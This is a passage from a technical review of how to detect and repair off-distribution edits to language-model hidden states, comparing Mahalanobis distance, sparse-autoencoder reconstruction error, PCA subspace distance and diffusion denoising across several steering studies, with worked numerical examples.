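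When the data form a single cloud, a denoiser is related to Mahalanobis distance because both penalise movement in directions where the data hardly vary. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026), which corrects the hidden states of networks trained to imitate an expert, gives a formula for the linear case. It rescales the activations, then multiplies each activation's coordinate along a direction with variance $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda / (\Lambda + \beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The coordinate therefore shrinks by a fraction $\beta / (\Lambda + \beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a coordinate of 10 in a direction with variance 100 moves by only 0.1, while a coordinate of 1 in a direction with variance 0.01 moves by 0.99.

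A diffusion model can learn more complicated shapes, but it takes far more computation to train. Luo and colleagues' longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor. Halving the remaining gap between the model's loss and its estimated minimum takes about 60 times as much computation. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might identify unusual activations, but leave this for future work.

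No single score in the example reliably detects all three points. Reconstruction error and nearest-neighbour distance complement each other, since one detects the point beside the cluster and the other detects the remaining two. It is an open question whether the same is true of real activations.

### Why an SAE pass is not a safe repair

If an edited state has a high reconstruction error, replacing it with its reconstruction removes the part the SAE can't represent, including everything it had failed to represent before the edit.

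In the earlier example, the edit moved the activation by 10 but did not change the SAE's reconstruction, which lies 31.6 from the original activation. The repair therefore removes the edit completely but leaves the state more than three times as far from the original as the edit did. If the edit had followed a decoder direction, the SAE would have reproduced it, however extreme it was, and the repair would not have removed it.

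Reconstruction can do damage even without an edit, as Luo and colleagues found when they tested an existing SAE on Llama 8B. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's final image activation with its SAE reconstruction, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 36.3%, even though the SAE was trained on the same dataset. Strengthening the active latents before decoding raised accuracy only to 39.5%.

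The same researchers got a much better result by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation. Accuracy then rose to 58.1%, slightly above the figure without steering. One could filter an edit made by some other method in a similar way:

$$x_{\text{filtered}} = x + \big(\hat{\tilde{x}} - \hat{x}\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{\tilde{x}}$ are the reconstructions before and after the edit. This keeps the original error and removes only the part of the edit that the SAE doesn't reproduce. It has two drawbacks. It may remove the part that made the edit work, and it leaves an edit made of decoder directions, which the same SAE can no longer score.

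An SAE reconstruction can also have a low error when it is passed through the SAE again, because it is built from decoder directions. So if an edited state is repaired by replacing it with its reconstruction, a low error afterward is not evidence that the repair worked. Denoising with a diffusion model is a more promising repair. It improved the fluency of steered text at the same concept strength, but it can remove information about the particular input.

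### Tests on edited states

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of a distance score on edited states, using Mahalanobis distance to decide how strongly to steer. The researchers collect activations from prompts that do and don't show the desired behaviour, reduce them with PCA, and measure the distance to the group that shows it. An activation counts as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile for that group. The method steers each activation as far as it can while keeping it below that threshold.

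For example, suppose the desired group is normally distributed around the origin, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 in two PCA dimensions. The 95th percentile of the distance is then 2.45. If an activation starts at $(-6, 1)$ and the steering vector points to the right, the condition is

$$\frac{(\alpha - 6)^2}{4} + 1^2 \le 2.45^2$$

and the largest strength that satisfies it is about 10.5. The activation passes the centre of the group and ends at $(4.5, 1)$, on its far edge. If it starts at $(-6, 3)$ instead, the line never enters the region, so the method chooses the nearest point on the line, $(0, 3)$. The steered activation is then out-of-distribution by the method's own definition.

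Vogels and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On three free-text writing tasks, their method had the best average rank of the four compared for changing the model's behaviour. But its text was less plausible than text from ordinary steering at a fixed strength, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability.

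One of the other methods resembles a probe edit, because it moves the activation along the steering vector until their dot product reaches a target. On a task about refusing harmful requests, this method reduced Gemma-2-2B's text to repeated fragments, with a perplexity of 18.1 and an average strength of 0.28. The method that limits the distance had a perplexity of 7.9 and an average strength of 0.12. But on another task, average strengths of 0.28 and 0.33 both gave normal text, with perplexities of about 4. Strength alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate damage, which supports measuring each edit against the data.

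The results don't show that using Mahalanobis distance improved the text. Ordinary steering at a low fixed strength, with no distance limit, did just as well on the refusal task with the same model, with a perplexity of 6.9. A looser threshold also made steering slightly more successful, but the researchers don't report whether it produced more broken text.

The method worked best when PCA kept only 30–42% of the variance, and the main experiments kept 40%. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating distances in many dimensions. As a result, the score ignores directions that together hold most of the variance, and an edit could go far off-manifold in them. The PCA's reconstruction error would measure exactly the movement that the score leaves out, so the two measures could be combined.

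Two other papers use the distance from a flat subspace, which is a PCA reconstruction error. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits a steering vector into parts inside and outside the subspace of ordinary activations, and tries to minimise the outside part. It learns the subspace from one activation from each of 500 prompts. Those activations can span at most 500 dimensions, so if the model's hidden state has thousands, some of the outside part may be ordinary too.

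*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) uses a similar distance to decide when to correct a model's activations. It learns a low-dimensional subspace from runs in which the model answered correctly, and intervenes only when the activations of attention heads drift too far from that subspace. It did better than three other methods on mathematics, programming and molecule generation. A large distance here means that a state is unlike those that lead to correct answers, not necessarily that it is unlike ordinary states.

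None of these studies reports how often a score catches damaging edits and how often it flags harmless ones. They report whether the final text or answer was good. Chatzoudis and colleagues evaluate their gate the same way. Their method comes closest to using SAE error to score an edit, but it measures the error before the edit. Hinjos and Urcelay measured the diffusion loss of steered protein activations and found that it rose with steering strength, but an average rise doesn't show how well the loss separates good edits from bad ones.

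To test whether reconstruction error detects damaging edits, researchers would need to label edits as damaging or harmless without using reconstruction error, for example from the fluency of the text and the answers to unrelated questions. They would also need to compare edits of equal length, because longer edits tend both to do more damage and to raise the error. Otherwise, a score that only measured length could appear to detect damage. In the example with the perpendicular displacement, the error after the edit is $\sqrt{1000 + \|\delta\|^2}$, which depends only on the length of the edit. Reconstruction error would be worth computing only if, among edits of the same length, it was higher for the damaging ones.
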